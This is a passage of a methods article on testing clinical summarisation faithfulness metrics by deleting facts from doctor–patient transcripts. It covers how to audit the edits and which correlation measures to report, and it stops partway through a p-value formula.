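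| Deleted text | Cases | Still enough: deletion irrelevant | Still enough: information repeated | No longer enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 1,200 | 156 | 67 | 977 |
| Optional phrases | 1,800 | 536 | 16 | 1,248 |
| Total | 3,000 | 692 | 83 | 2,225 |

In 775 cases, about a quarter, the evidence still supported or refuted the claim after the deletion. In one case, the evidence was that Efraim Diveroli received "four years in federal prison". The claim is only that he was sentenced to federal prison, so deleting "four" makes no difference.

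Atanasova and colleagues chose the cases by how three fact-checking models classified the evidence left after deletion, so the quarter isn't a general failure rate for deletion. Annotators found the remaining evidence sufficient in 570 of the 1,000 cases that all three models classified as sufficient, 28 of the 1,000 that all three classified as insufficient, and 177 of the 1,000 on which the models disagreed. A different mix of these groups could have given any rate from about 3% to 57%.

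Most of these failures also arise because Atanasova and colleagues worked in the opposite direction to Leave-N-out. They chose a phrase in the evidence and then asked whether the claim needed it. BN and colleagues start with a fact in the note and look for its support, so they should rarely delete something irrelevant. Repetition is a bigger worry for them. It was rare in SufficientFacts, where the evidence is at most a few sentences long, but a doctor and patient can return to the same complaint many times in 50 or more turns.

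The kind of fact also affects how hard its absence is to detect. The models correctly recognized insufficient evidence in 63% of cases with a missing date modifier but only 21% with a missing adverb. For instance, one claim is that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" a screenplay. With "heavily" removed, the evidence still shows that he revised it, and a model can easily overlook the difference. A test that mostly removes ages and dates may therefore be easier than one that removes "mild" or "occasionally". The seven categories in Leave-N-out make it possible to check whether one kind of fact dominates at some values of N.

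Atanasova and colleagues also used deletion to create training examples. Training on these examples raised the models' F1 scores on SufficientFacts by up to 17.8 points. F1 is a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. A metric trained this way might do unusually well on a removal test because its training data included similar edits.

### Nested or separate selections

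An editor can produce versions with N = 1, 2 and 3 by removing one fact, then a second, then a third, as in Mr Hill's table. This design is nested, because each version lacks everything the previous one lacked. The editor could instead make a fresh selection for each N. BN and colleagues describe selecting N facts from a note, which fits either design.

The choice of facts matters because some unsupported facts are easier for a metric to miss than others. For example, a metric's score might fall by 0.30 when hypertension is removed from the source, but by only 0.05 when age or sex is removed.

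| N | Nested selection | Score | Separate selection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.00 | None | 1.00 |
| 1 | Hypertension | 0.70 | Hypertension | 0.70 |
| 2 | Hypertension, age | 0.65 | Age, sex | 0.90 |
| 3 | All three | 0.60 | All three | 0.60 |

The metric responds correctly to every missing fact, and in the nested design its score falls at each step. With separate selections, the score rises between N = 1 and N = 2, which looks like a mistake. Averaging over many documents or selections would remove most of this noise, but a single note might have only two or three versions.

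Nested versions also show the effect of one fact at a time, as the difference between neighboring scores. But a nested series up to N = 5 covers only five facts, while five separate selections can cover as many as 15. Mistakes also carry over from one version to the next, so if the editor leaves lisinopril in the transcript at N = 1, it will probably still be there at N = 5.

Using a language model to remove the facts can also introduce unrelated changes. If the model edits its own previous version each time, the transcript at N = 5 has been rewritten five times, and its style may have drifted. If the model starts again from the original with a longer list of facts to remove, the versions may differ in wording unrelated to the extra fact. Deleting fixed passages avoids both problems, as long as the passages for different facts don't overlap.

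The nested design seems better for most purposes, ideally with the facts removed in several random orders for each note. A fixed order, such as always removing the diagnosis first, would make it hard to separate the effect of the number of missing facts from the effect of their type.

### Writing the source from a known list

Much of this difficulty comes from having to find every trace of a fact in a finished conversation. An alternative is to start with the facts and generate the document from them. Ahn and Khosmood (2022) did this for crime reports in *Evaluation of Automatic Text Summarization using Synthetic Facts*. They filled in a table of facts, such as the victim's age and sex, the number of attackers, the place and the time. A program then inserted these facts into sentence patterns they had written by hand using common words from a collection of news articles.

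The system evaluates summarisers. Like FActScore, it measures the share of a summary's facts that match the source. In one example, three men stab a woman at a restaurant at 8 p.m. on a Friday. One model's summary puts the attack "in the early hours of Friday morning", an error that is easy to recognize because the time is in the table.

The same method would suit a removal test. A researcher could remove the place of the attack by leaving it out of the table and using sentence patterns that don't need it. The example report mentions the restaurant twice, but the program inserted both mentions and could omit both, so no one would have to search the text for remaining mentions. N would be exact as long as the facts were independent.

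Implied facts remain a problem. Ahn and Khosmood point out that their system has trouble matching "a woman is stabbed" in the source with "a woman is injured" in a summary, even though the first implies the second. Removing "injured" from the table would have no effect if "stabbed" stayed.

The documents are also stilted. The example begins with "A 44 years old female victim" and states nearly every fact outright, whereas a patient might reveal a fact through a half-finished answer and a later correction. A current language model could turn a list of facts into a much more natural conversation, but it might add details that aren't in the list, such as the name of a blood pressure drug. Writing a new conversation for each N would also change the wording throughout. A better method would probably be to generate one conversation, record which passage expresses each fact, and delete those passages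 in turn.

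## How can you check that the chosen facts are gone and the rest is intact?

When an editor records N = 2, the number describes what the editor meant to do. It takes four checks to find out whether the edit worked:

- A reader can no longer find or infer the removed facts.
- The source still supports every other fact that it supported before.
- The conversation is still fluent and coherent.
- Its length and style don't drift as N increases.

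N is wrong if the transcript still mentions a chosen fact or has lost another fact by accident. Clumsy wording or a shorter transcript doesn't make N wrong, but it can affect the metric's score.

### What the medical scribes corrected

BN and colleagues had medical scribes, who write notes for clinicians, check the Leave-N-out transcripts and correct them by hand. The scribes corrected 428 lines in 570 transcripts, or 0.75 per transcript, so at least 142 transcripts needed no correction. If a line is one speaker's turn, the scribes changed about 1.4% of the lines.

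This suggests that the language model usually removed what it was told to remove. But the figure counts only the mistakes that the scribes noticed, and it counts lines rather than facts. A single overlooked line makes a removal fail, so the 428 corrections could have fixed failed removals for as many as 428 facts. BN and colleagues don't report how many facts they removed, so readers can't calculate a failure rate per fact. The scribes' stated job was to make sure that each fact was gone, which may not have included checking for accidental losses. The paper also doesn't report how well the scribes agreed with each other or give a separate fluency score, although natural flow was one aim of the rewriting.

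A stricter review of similar edits found many failures. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed facts from clinical notes and left the conversations unchanged to test whether language models notice omissions. They first mapped where each note stated each fact, and found that 574 of 1,791 facts (32%) appeared in more than one place. They then tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact. A panel of models from different families accepted only 71 of the results. In most of the rejected edits, the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

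Leave-N-out may have had a similar failure rate before the scribes' repairs, since conversations between patients and doctors probably contain more repetition than notes do. Fox and colleagues discarded their failed cases instead of repairing them. This makes wrong labels less likely, but it leaves a dataset with too many facts that were easy to remove.

### Checking every fact separately

The most direct check is to take the summary's facts one by one and ask whether the edited source supports each of them. Write s_i(D) = 1 if source D supports fact i, and 0 if it doesn't. If R is the set of facts that the editor chose to remove, a clean edit gives

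s_i(D_N) = 0 for every fact i in R

s_i(D_N) = s_i(D_0) for every other fact i

The reviewer, whether a person or a model, should see the removed and kept facts mixed together, without knowing which are which. Someone who expects a fact to be missing may stop looking for it too soon. It also helps to ask for the supporting line whenever the reviewer marks a fact as present in the document.

Asking separate questions matters most for catching accidental losses, because a lost fact leaves nothing in the text to notice. Fox and colleagues had eight versions of a language-model judge score complete notes and copies with one error. The judges gave the copy the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Ties counted as half, so chance is 50%.

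Two methods that first listed the transcript's facts and then looked for each one in the note did better. They still flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, and they wrongly flagged 2.7% and 6.2% of complete notes. Checking is easier in a removal test because the list of facts already exists.

Human annotators also benefit from separate questions. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators can be lenient, labelling some sentences faithful even though parts of them were unsupported.

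But human review is slow, and reviewers disagree. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts each spent 30 hours marking unsupported content in 100 summaries written by doctors, and another 6 hours reaching agreement. They found 2.86 problems per summary, but had agreed on only 1.55 of these. Reviewers also bring in what they already know. Keeping common knowledge and assumptions out of their answers was one of the things annotators struggled with most in Atanasova and colleagues' qualification test. A clinical reviewer needs some outside knowledge to see that a drug name reveals a diagnosis, so reviewers need instructions on which inferences count.

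An entailment model can run the same checks with far fewer resources, but the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of facts. If the model judges each fact correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of judging all ten facts in a short summary correctly. For a note with 50 facts, the chance is about 8%.

The model may also be more reliable when it marks a fact as missing than when it marks one as present. The three models that Atanasova and colleagues used were nearly always right when they all classified the evidence as insufficient, but often wrong when they all classified it as sufficient. Those models date from 2018 and 2019, and newer ones are probably better. Still, it makes sense to have people check every removed fact that the model marks as present, along with a sample of the kept facts that it marks as present, especially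 those close to an edit.

The checker should also use a different model from the metric under test. If a researcher discards every version where the checker disagrees with the intended labels, that leaves only the versions its model already gets right. A metric built on the same model will then look better than it is.

### Checking the ingredients first

*MiniCheck* avoids searching a long text by checking the material for a passage before trusting the passage. The researchers made part of its training data in five steps:

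1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact together but not separately.
3. GPT-4 writes a passage that expresses all of these sentences in its own words. This passage supports the claim.
4. The researchers drop one sentence from one pair, and GPT-4 writes a new passage from the rest.
5. GPT-4 judges whether the other sentence of the pair, combined with the claim's other atomic facts, still entails the target fact. The researchers keep the new passage only if the answer is no.

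Suppose the target fact is that Mr Hill is 35, and the two sentences are "Mr Hill is a year older than his wife" and "His wife is 34." Without the second sentence, a reader can no longer work out his age. But if the claim also said that he was ten years younger than his 45-year-old brother, the reader still could, and step 5 would reject the passage.

The paper argues that GPT-4 is more accurate at this step than it would be on the whole passage, because it reads only a sentence and a few facts. But the finished passage is never checked, so this step would miss cases where GPT-4 put the missing fact back while writing or left out a different one.

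To check the labels, three of the researchers judged 40 of these passages and claims without seeing them, then settled their disagreements. The automatic labels matched the final verdicts in 80% of cases, and the average individual annotator matched them in 85%. Some of the mismatches were matters of interpretation. For example, one claim was that a woman lived with James Ballard and later married him in Spean Bridge, but in the passage the couple were only described as being there after the wedding.

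The sample included both supported and unsupported claims, so 80% isn't the success rate of the removals alone. Wrong labels are also a bigger problem in a test than in training, because a model can learn from data in which a fifth of the labels are wrong, but a good metric would appear to fail on the mislabeled examples. A removal test that borrowed this method should therefore also check the finished transcript.

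### A correct total with the wrong facts

Suppose Mr Hill's full note contains ten facts, and the original transcript supports all of them. An editor tries to remove his hypertension and his penicillin allergy from the transcript. The hypertension remains because the doctor mentions it again at the end of the visit. The allergy is gone, but the editor deleted the whole answer in which Mr Hill mentioned it, and in that answer he had also said that he doesn't smoke.

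| Fact in the note | Intended status | Status found by the audit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is 35 years old | Supported | Supported | Correct |
| Is male | Supported | Supported | Correct |
| Has hypertension | Unsupported | Supported | Removal failed |
| Has knee pain | Supported | Supported | Correct |
| Pain began after a run | Supported | Supported | Correct |
| Is allergic to penicillin | Unsupported | Unsupported | Correct |
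| Doesn't smoke | Supported | Unsupported | Lost by accident |
| Knee is swollen | Supported | Supported | Correct |
| Will have an X-ray | Supported | Supported | Correct |
| Will return in two weeks | Supported | Supported | Correct |
| **Number unsupported** | **2** | **2** | **Total correct, two labels wrong** |

An audit that only counted unsupported facts would pass this edit. But a perfect metric would list the allergy and the smoking as errors, and scoring it against the intended labels would give one hit, one false alarm and one miss. Its precision (the share of reported errors that are real) and recall (the share of real errors that it reports) would both be 50%.

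In general, the number of unsupported facts after editing is

U_N = U_0 + N − F + C

U_0 is the number before editing, F is the number of chosen facts whose status didn't change, and C is the number of other facts lost by accident. Here, U_2 = 0 + 2 − 1 + 1 = 2.

If each removal fails with probability p and deletes q other facts on average, the expected total is roughly U_0 + N(1 − p + q). When p and q are equal, a perfect metric's count still rises by one per removal on average, so the correlation between N and the score may look fine, but results about particular kinds of fact can still be wrong. BN and colleagues report separate correlations for "high severity" facts, which means every category except age and sex. If an editor tried to remove a diagnosis and removed the patient's age instead, the removal would be wrongly counted as high severity, even though the total would be right.

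### Unsupported facts before any editing

The table assumes that U_0 = 0, but the notes used in Leave-N-out often contain errors. For *Objectify, Don't Delete* (Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues, 2026), clinicians compared 40 ACI-Bench notes with their transcripts and found at least one hallucinated sentence in 32 of the notes. In total, 102 of the 1,878 sentences were hallucinated. One note records tenderness in the left wrist of a patient who came in with pain in the right arm.

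That averages about 2.6 unsupported sentences per note at N = 0, even after the clean-up by Yim and colleagues. Their annotators' markings had overlapped well, with an F1 score of 0.85 out of 1.

The exact number of defective sentences is uncertain. On their first pass, Gupta and colleagues' clinicians marked only 44. A language-model judge checked the same notes, and an adjudicator ruled on all 150 disagreements between the judge and the clinicians. This raised the total to 102. The adjudicator knew the judge's verdicts and may have leaned towards them. However, a second clinician who relabelled ten of the notes without seeing the judge's output also marked more defects than the first. The two clinicians agreed on which notes contained errors, but only moderately on which sentences did (kappa 0.41).

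Fox and colleagues audited 45 ACI-Bench notes and found material discrepancies in all of them, an average of 7.1 per note. Their count includes omissions, which don't matter here because a summary is allowed to be incomplete.

Summaries of hospital stays can contain much more unsupported content. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) compares about a million sentences from discharge summaries with the notes written during each stay, and classes 59% of them as unsupported. An automatic rule classified the sentences and may have rejected some good paraphrases, but only 60% of the medical terms in the summaries had a match in the notes. In one summary, a patient received Robitussin with codeine for her cough, while the matching notes mention only an occasional cough.

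Errors already present at N = 0 don't affect the slope within one note, but they change how many errors a metric should report. If a metric reports three errors in an unedited note, it may be correct, but a researcher who assumes the note is clean will record three false alarms. Original errors also distort comparisons between notes. A note with four of them has five unsupported facts at N = 1, more than a clean note has at N = 3.

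The audit should therefore begin with the unedited pair. Fox and colleagues repaired their notes before using them, but 17 of the 98 still failed the strictest check. Gupta and colleagues left the text unchanged and published corrected labels, because automatic repair would have made the reference notes partly a product of the system they were evaluating. Labelling also seems better for a removal test, because the summary keeps its original wording and the editor can see which facts to avoid.

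### Blind comparison with an expert's edits

To check fluency and coherence, a researcher can show raters edited and unedited transcripts in random order, without telling them N, and ask how natural each one sounds. The right standard is the original transcript rather than polished prose, because an edited passage could stand out by being too tidy. Real speech is full of false starts, and some of ACI-Bench's transcripts come from automatic speech recognition.

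Gharsallah and colleagues ran a blind test of this kind on edited answers to questions. Their September 2026 paper reuses the experiments from a 2025 workshop paper unchanged. A language model first paraphrases a correct answer, which becomes level A0. A program finds the names, numbers and descriptive words in it and ignores any that also appear in the question. The language model ranks the rest by importance, and the program divides the most important ones into four groups. The model then falsifies one group at a time, so each level from A1 to A4 keeps the errors of the previous level and adds more.

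In one answer about American independence, A1 moves the adoption of the Declaration from July 4 to August 5, 1776. By A4, the colonies are breaking away from Spanish rule. A1 also still has Congress voting for independence "two days earlier, on July 2", which contradicts the August 5 date. Coherence needs its own check because a metric could detect this contradiction without using the correct answer.

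For the blind test, a human expert wrote answers at the same five levels for 20 questions. Two evaluators saw the machine's and the expert's versions side by side and chose the one that better fitted the intended level, or said that both were good or both bad. At A0, 95% of the pairs were ties, so the researchers excluded that level and analysed the other 80 pairs. Each pair scored +1 if the evaluators preferred the machine's version, −1 if they preferred the expert's, and 0 for a tie or a mixed result.

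Gharsallah and colleagues decided in advance to treat the machine as no worse than the expert if the mean score was reliably above −0.1. The mean was 0.125, with a lower confidence bound of 0.025, so the machine met this criterion. They report that 82.5% of the pairs were ties.

The 82.5% tie figure overstates how similar the evaluators found the two versions. Both evaluators rated both versions good in only 32 of the 80 pairs, so the ties must include many pairs where only one evaluator did. The mean of 0.125 fits a different count, in which one evaluator's preference decides the pair if the other has none. That count gives 27 pairs favoring the machine, 17 favoring the expert, and 36 favoring neither.

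The evaluators also agreed little more than chance would predict. They gave the same answer for 41 pairs, or 51.25%, when the frequency of their answers alone would have produced 45.02%:

kappa = (0.5125 − 0.4502) ÷ (1 − 0.4502) = 0.113

Kappa tends to be low when one answer is very common, as "both are good" was here, so the evaluators weren't necessarily careless. But two other evaluators might well have preferred different versions, and 80 pairs from 20 questions is a small sample.

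A language model's edit can match an expert's and still be wrong. Some changes left an answer's main point intact, and the evaluators weren't told whether to accept these. The test is decent evidence that a language model can write graded errors about as well as a person, but each edit still needs checking.

Gharsallah and colleagues then used 500 answers, five for each of 100 questions, to test metrics that compare an answer with the correct one. Direct judges score the whole answer, while claim-checking pipelines split it into claims and check each one. Scores should fall as the errors increase, so a perfect result is −1 for both Pearson's correlation and Kendall's tau. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Kendall's tau measures how well they rank the error levels.

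| Method | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judges (six open-weight models) | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| Claim-checking with RAGAS and GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claim-checking with Gemma 3 12B and an entailment model | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Claim-checking with Llama 3.3 70B and an entailment model | −0.83 | −0.94 |

All three pipelines beat all six judges. A stronger language model can't fully explain this, because Llama 3.3 70B appears in both groups and its Pearson correlation was only −0.74 as a direct judge. The test's design may have helped the pipelines, because the errors replace one small piece of information after another, which suits a metric that counts claims. RAGAS's average score fell from about 1 at A0 to about 0.2 at A4, close to the share of facts that the editing leaves unchanged.

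These models are also fairly old and were working on short answers, so the size of the gap may be different for current models reading a whole clinic visit.

### Perplexity

A cheaper check on fluency is perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts a text. For a text of T words (in practice, word pieces),

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(word t | all earlier words))

A low value means the words were easy to predict. Researchers can compute the value for every transcript without paying anyone, and they get the same answer each time.

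But one bad edit hardly changes the average for a long transcript. Suppose an edit leaves a garbled ten-word line in a transcript of 1,300 words, and each of the ten words is about 20 times less probable than it would otherwise be, which lowers its log probability by about 3. The average log probability falls by 10 × 3 ÷ 1,300, or 0.023, so perplexity rises by only 2.3%. It's better to compute perplexity for only the edited lines and their neighbors.

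Predictable text isn't always coherent. "As I said, we'll keep you on the same dose" is an ordinary thing for a doctor to say, but it no longer refers to anything if the editor has deleted every mention of the drug. Removing facts can also lower perplexity, because a rare word like "lisinopril" is hard to predict. And a language model's rewriting is often more predictable than human speech, especially to a similar model. Perplexity could therefore improve as N rises while the conversation gets worse.

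### Length and style

Length is the easiest of these properties to check. If each removal deletes 25 words from a 1,300-word transcript, the version with N = 5 is about 10% shorter than the original. A researcher should compare each version with its own original, because longer visits contain more facts to remove and may supply most of the high-N versions. The same comparison works for simple style features, such as the number of turns, the length of the patient's answers and the number of questions.

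Even when the averages match, the edits may have changed something nobody measured. A broader check is to train a model to predict N from the edited transcript alone, then test it on visits not used in training. Schuster and colleagues found hidden clues in a similar way, using a classifier given only the claims, without their evidence.

If the model can tell edited documents from originals better than chance, it may be responding to signs of the editing or to the missing content itself. A record of a doctor's visit with no diagnosis, for example, looks incomplete however well it was edited. Testing the model on harmless edits of similar size would help separate the two explanations.

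## Which correlation should be computed, and how certain is it?

Once the edits pass these checks, a researcher runs the metric on every version of every document. Each row of the resulting table holds a document, a value of N and a score. A correlation coefficient summarizes the table as one number between −1 and 1. A faithfulness score should fall as facts disappear, so its ideal correlation with N is −1. The ideal for a count of errors is +1.

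The result depends on the coefficient and on how the researcher groups the versions. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) combined three coefficients with four groupings and used the 12 combinations to rank 32 metrics. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings, no two combinations gave the same ranking. Changing the grouping affected the rankings more than changing the coefficient did.

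### Straight lines and correct order

Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line. If version i lacks N_i facts and gets the score M_i, and N̄ and M̄ are the averages, then

r = Σ(N_i − N̄)(M_i − M̄) ÷ √[Σ(N_i − N̄)² × Σ(M_i − M̄)²]

Spearman's ρ (rho) is Pearson's r applied to ranks instead of the values themselves. If there are no ties, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd_i² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

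where n is the number of versions and d_i is the difference between a version's rank on N and its rank on the score.

Kendall's τ (tau) compares the versions two at a time. The usual form, which adjusts for ties, is

τ_b = (P − Q) ÷ √[(P + Q + T_N)(P + Q + T_M)]

P is the number of pairs in which the version with more missing facts has the higher score, and Q is the number in which it has the lower score. T_N is the number of pairs that tie only on N, and T_M is the number that tie only on the score.

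Two invented metrics show how the coefficients can disagree about one document:

| | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden drop | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| One step wrong | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.30 | −0.92 | −0.80 | −0.67 |

The first metric puts all four versions in the right order but falls steeply after the first removal. The second stays closer to a straight line but puts two versions in the wrong order. Pearson's r favors the second metric, and the other two coefficients favor the first.

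BN and colleagues require only that the score move consistently in one direction as facts are removed, but they measure this with Pearson's r, which is lower when the trend is curved, even if it never reverses. Pearson's r suits an error count, which should rise by one for each fact removed. For other scores, Spearman's or Kendall's rank correlation fits the requirement better.

Pearson's r is also sensitive to extreme values. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example in which one outlier raises r to 0.99, while Kendall's τ is only 0.82. A few transcripts with a very large N could have a similar effect in a removal test.

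Researchers haven't settled on a standard correlation coefficient. Herserant and Guigue (2025) note in *AllSummedUp* that the SummEval paper used Kendall, the paper on the metric QuestEval used Pearson, and the papers on two newer metrics, G-Eval and UniEval, used Spearman. Correlations from different papers are therefore often not comparable, even on the same data.

### Ties in N and in the scores

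A removal test has many ties in N, because versions of different documents can have the same N. With three documents, each at the same four levels of N, 12 of the 66 pairs of versions tie on N. Suppose a metric scores every version at a lower N above every version at a higher N, but never gives two versions the same score. Its τ_b is −54 ÷ √(54 × 66), or −0.90, so even perfect ordering doesn't reach −1.

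Deutsch and colleagues argue that a metric should get credit for predicting ties correctly, so they prefer pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the metric orders correctly or correctly ties. Suppose six texts contain 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 errors. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first metric misorders one of the 15 pairs, and the second separates six pairs that should tie. Their τ_b values are almost equal, at 0.78 and 0.77, but their pairwise accuracies are 93% and 60%.

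This makes sense for error counts if the original summaries contain no errors, but not for the share of supported facts, because two missing facts should lower that score to 0.80 in a ten-fact note and only to 0.96 in a 50-fact note. Within one document that has a single version at each N, there are no ties to predict, and pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order.

If a metric gives every version of a document the same score, Pearson's correlation is undefined for that document because the denominator is zero. Software often leaves such documents out of the average. A metric whose scores don't change for 90 documents but correlate perfectly for the other ten could then get a perfect average.

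Deutsch and colleagues showed that this can happen with real data. They sorted the scores of Metric-X, a translation metric, into a few equal-width bands. This made many scores identical, so the difficult groups dropped out and the average correlation rose substantially.

If a metric gives every version of a document the same score, the correlation is undefined. One remedy is to count it as zero. The researchers object that this would be unfair where the human scores also tie. That objection doesn't apply to a removal test, because N differs between the versions, so a flat score means the metric failed to respond. Anyone running the test should also report how many documents had flat scores.

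### Why the sign matters

BN and colleagues take the absolute value of each correlation to compare error counts with faithfulness scores, but this hides metrics whose correlation has the wrong sign. A faithfulness score with a correlation of +0.40 would appear as good as one with −0.40, even though the first tends to be higher for summaries with more unsupported facts.

It's easy to avoid this by deciding in advance whether each metric should rise or fall, and reversing the sign for those that should fall. A positive result then always means that the metric moved in the right direction.

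Absolute values also make useless metrics look slightly useful. With 570 independent transcripts, a metric unrelated to N would typically get a correlation about 0.03 away from zero by chance. Positive and negative correlations would cancel out over many repetitions, but their absolute values wouldn't. The problem is much worse if a researcher takes the absolute value of each document's correlation before averaging. A document with only two versions always has a correlation of exactly −1 or 1, unless the scores tie, so nearly every metric would appear perfect.

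### Why a correlation says nothing about calibration

Adding a constant to every score leaves Pearson's r unchanged, and so does multiplying every score by a positive number. A metric can therefore have a perfect correlation and still report the wrong number of errors:

| True number of errors | Counter 1 | Counter 2 | Counter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
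| 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| **Pearson's r** | **1** | **1** | **1** |
| **Slope** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
| **Mean count error** | **0** | **4** | **1.5** |

The slope is the average change in the score for each removed fact:

b = Σ(N_i − N̄)(M_i − M̄) ÷ Σ(N_i − N̄)²

It shows that Counter 3 reports two errors for every real one, but not that Counter 2 adds four false alarms to every summary. The mean count error captures those false alarms because it averages the absolute difference between the reported and true counts. The true count should come from the audit of the edited transcript and include any errors that were in the summary from the start.

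Without such an audit, a researcher can subtract the unedited version's count from each edited version's count. The difference should be about N. BN and colleagues found that their fact-based metrics undercounted, and a slope would show by how much.

For a metric that reports the share of supported facts, the right slope is −1 ÷ K in a summary with K facts.

A metric's average score can correlate strongly with the number of errors even when the metric is poorly calibrated. *Just ClozE!* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that FactCC's average score on one-sentence BBC news summaries fell as the number of wrong names and other entities rose, with a correlation of −0.92. But FactCC gave the original reference summaries an average of only 22.4 out of 100, slightly less than the 23.7 it gave randomly chosen summaries of other articles.

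### Pooled, within-document and level-mean correlations

Suppose a steady metric and a noisy one each score versions of the same three documents:

| | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady metric** | | | | |
| Document A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Document B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Document C | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
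| **Noisy metric** | | | | |
| Document A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Document B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Document C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The steady metric loses exactly 0.05 with each removed fact. The noisy metric's score goes up in five of the nine steps, when it should go down every time. The three ways of grouping the versions give very different pictures of them:

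| Pearson's r | Steady metric | Noisy metric |
|---|---|---|
| Within-document (one r per document, then the average) | −1.00 | −0.32 |
| Level-mean (one r for the four averages) | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Pooled (one r for all 12 versions) | −0.26 | −0.34 |

Only the within-document correlation clearly separates the two metrics. The level-mean correlation is very high for both, and the pooled correlation ranks the noisy metric higher.

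The steady metric does badly in the pooled calculation because its scores also differ between documents. If every document has the same values of N,

r² = b² × variance of N ÷ (b² × variance of N + variance between documents + noise)

For the steady metric, this is 0.0031 ÷ (0.0031 + 0.0417 + 0), or 0.07, so r is −0.26. Nearly all the variation in its scores comes from the documents and is unrelated to N.

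Even a perfect metric can be affected, because the original summaries contain different numbers of errors. Gupta and colleagues found an average of about 2.6 hallucinated sentences in the ACI-Bench notes that they checked. If such errors were scattered at random, the variance between notes would also be about 2.6. An error counter that never made a mistake would then have a pooled correlation of only 0.57 with N, for N from 0 to 3:

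r = √[1.25 ÷ (1.25 + 2.6)] = 0.57

The ceiling would be higher for a wider range of N. BN and colleagues don't say whether they pooled the versions, but their description suggests they did. If so, their highest correlation of 0.45 may be closer to the ceiling than it looks.

Pooling can even reverse the sign of the correlation if the documents have different values of N. For instance, long visits may supply most of the high-N versions and also get higher scores for some unrelated reason. *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) gives a real example from psychology, in which eleven people each completed four blocks of a visual search task. The correlation between response time and accuracy was −0.41 within individuals but +0.38 across all 44 pooled blocks.

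Their method, repeated-measures correlation, fits parallel lines to the data, with one slope for everyone but a separate starting level for each person. In a removal test, documents take the place of people:

r_rm = ±√[SS_N ÷ (SS_N + SS_error)]

SS_N is the variation in scores that the common slope explains, and SS_error is the variation that neither the slope nor the differences between documents explain. The correlation has the same sign as the slope. It is −1.00 for the steady metric and −0.34 for the noisy one.

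Repeated-measures correlation seems better than averaging separate correlations when each document has few versions, as is probably true of Leave-N-out, because a correlation over two or three points is very crude. It combines all the documents before dividing, so a document with flat scores weakens the result instead of dropping out. Its main limitation is that it fits a straight line with the same slope to every document.

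One argument for pooling is that Gao and colleagues found pooled Pearson correlations were the best of their 12 measures at telling metrics apart and gave the most consistent rankings when the data were split in half. But those tests compared metrics with human ratings, which can reflect real differences in quality between texts on different inputs. N does not reflect those differences, because an edited version of a clean note and one of a faulty note can have the same N.

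A pooled correlation is still useful if a hospital wants to compare notes from different visits. In that case, the researcher should correlate the score with the total number of unsupported facts, including the original errors.

### Why GO FIGURE's correlations were so high

Level-mean correlations are common in tests with graded errors. Gabriel and colleagues used them in GO FIGURE, a framework of five conditions that a metric should meet. They took 500 source-summary pairs from each of three datasets: one-sentence BBC summaries (XSum), longer news summaries (CNN/DailyMail), and summaries of written conversations (SAMSum).

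For boundedness, they used the average score of the reference summaries as the upper limit and the score of a randomly chosen summary as the lower one. For sensitivity, they correlated the average score with the number of errors (one to three) they had tried to add to each reference summary. They repeated this for different kinds of error to test robustness, and for the three datasets to test generality. For human correlation, they compared scores with people's annotations of model-written summaries.

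Some of the errors were entity errors, such as changing "Irish Taoiseach" to "Canadian Taoiseach" or swapping pronouns. The others negated a verb or replaced an adjective or adverb with its opposite. For entity errors, all ten metrics, including ROUGE-1, which only counts shared words, had correlations of −0.99 or −1.00 on CNN/DailyMail and SAMSum.

The results on XSum were less uniform. The average ROUGE-1 score was 10.61 for the original summaries and 10.76, 10.86 and 10.92 for those with one, two and three non-entity errors, so its correlation with the number of errors was +0.98. This may be because negating a verb adds common words like "did" and "not", which the article is likely to contain. If Gabriel and colleagues had reported the absolute values of the correlations, ROUGE-1 would have seemed almost perfect.

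These correlations look much stronger than they are, since each comes from only three averages. BLANC-Help, which measures how much a summary helps a model fill in missing words in the source, scored 5.73, 5.46 and 5.30 on XSum with entity errors. The correlation was −0.99, but the p-value was 0.09. A p-value is the chance of getting a correlation at least this far from zero if there were no real relationship. For three points with normally distributed noise,

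p = (2 ÷ π) × arccos|r|

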